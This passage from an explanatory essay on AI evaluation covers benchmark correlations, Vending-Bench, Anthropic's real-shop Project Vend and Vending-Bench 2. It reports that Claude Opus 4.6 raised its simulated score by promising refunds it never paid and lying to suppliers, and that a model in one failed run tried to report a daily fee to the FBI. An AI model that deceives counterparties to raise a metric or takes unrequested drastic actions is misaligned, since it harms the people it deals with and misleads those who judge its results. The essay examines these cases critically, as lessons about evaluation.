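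The pattern makes sense, since *Sokoban* requires planning several steps ahead and *Ace Attorney* requires close reading. It suggests that a varied set of games can show more about a model than a single overall score can. But two tests can also correlate because something else raises scores on both. Larger and newer models do better at most things, so a group that mixes old and new models will show correlations between many pairs of tests. To find out whether *Sokoban* adds any information beyond this general improvement, one would have to compare models of about the same age and size.

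The other tests, mostly questions with known answers, aren't real work either. If game scores correlate at 0.8 with a benchmark, and the benchmark correlates at 0.8 with success in a job, the correlation between game scores and job success could be anywhere from 0.28 to 1. The relationship could therefore be weak, and comparing benchmarks with one another can't settle how weak.

### A simulated shop and a real one

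Researchers have tested general models at running a vending machine, both in simulation and in real life. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by Axel Backlund and Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs, put models in charge of a simulated machine. Each model started with $500, paid a $2 daily fee, ordered goods by email and set the prices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ended with an average of about $2,200. One person who tried the task once, without practice, ended with $844.

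The model was less reliable than its average suggests. It finished its worst run with less than it started with. In one failed run, it wrongly concluded that its deliveries had not arrived, decided to close the business, and tried to report the continuing $2 fee to the FBI as a crime.

In the spring of 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs let a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, run a real shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop's value fell from about $1,000 to under $800. Employees talked the model into discounts, and it sold them tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. It also ignored an offer of $100 for a pack of soft drinks that cost $15, and for a time asked customers to pay into an account that did not exist.

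Anyone reading the simulation's scores would have expected the real shop to make a profit. The simulated customers bought more or less depending on things like price and weather, but they never asked for discounts, which cost the real shop the most money. As with the simulated milk customers, the model had trouble with something the simulator left out.

Both versions later improved. In December 2025, Anthropic reported that newer Claude models with better tools for tracking costs and stock had largely stopped losing money, but people could still mislead them. The shop's model was ready to sign a contract to buy onions at a later date for a fixed price until someone pointed out that a 1958 US law forbids trading in onion futures. *Wall Street Journal* journalists, who had a similar machine in their newsroom, got the model running it to give away most of the stock, which left the machine more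 than $1,000 in debt.

Andon Labs used what it had learned from real vending machines to build a harder simulation, *Vending-Bench 2*, with suppliers who overcharge and customers who demand refunds. In February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 turned $500 into about $8,000 over a simulated year. Andon Labs found that the model had promised refunds it never paid and lied to suppliers to get lower prices. The score is the balance at the end of the year, so this conduct raised it, whereas a real shop that behaved this way would eventually lose customers or face a lawsuit.

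Results in the two experiments improved together, which is mild evidence that the simulation measures something relevant. They can't show whether it ranks models correctly, because Anthropic used only its own models in its shop. Checking that would require running several companies' models in comparable shops for a long time. If two models differed by £100 in average monthly profit, and luck moved each month's profit by about £200, the calculation used for the new shop layout shows that telling them apart would take 32 months in each shop, and newer models would have replaced both by then.
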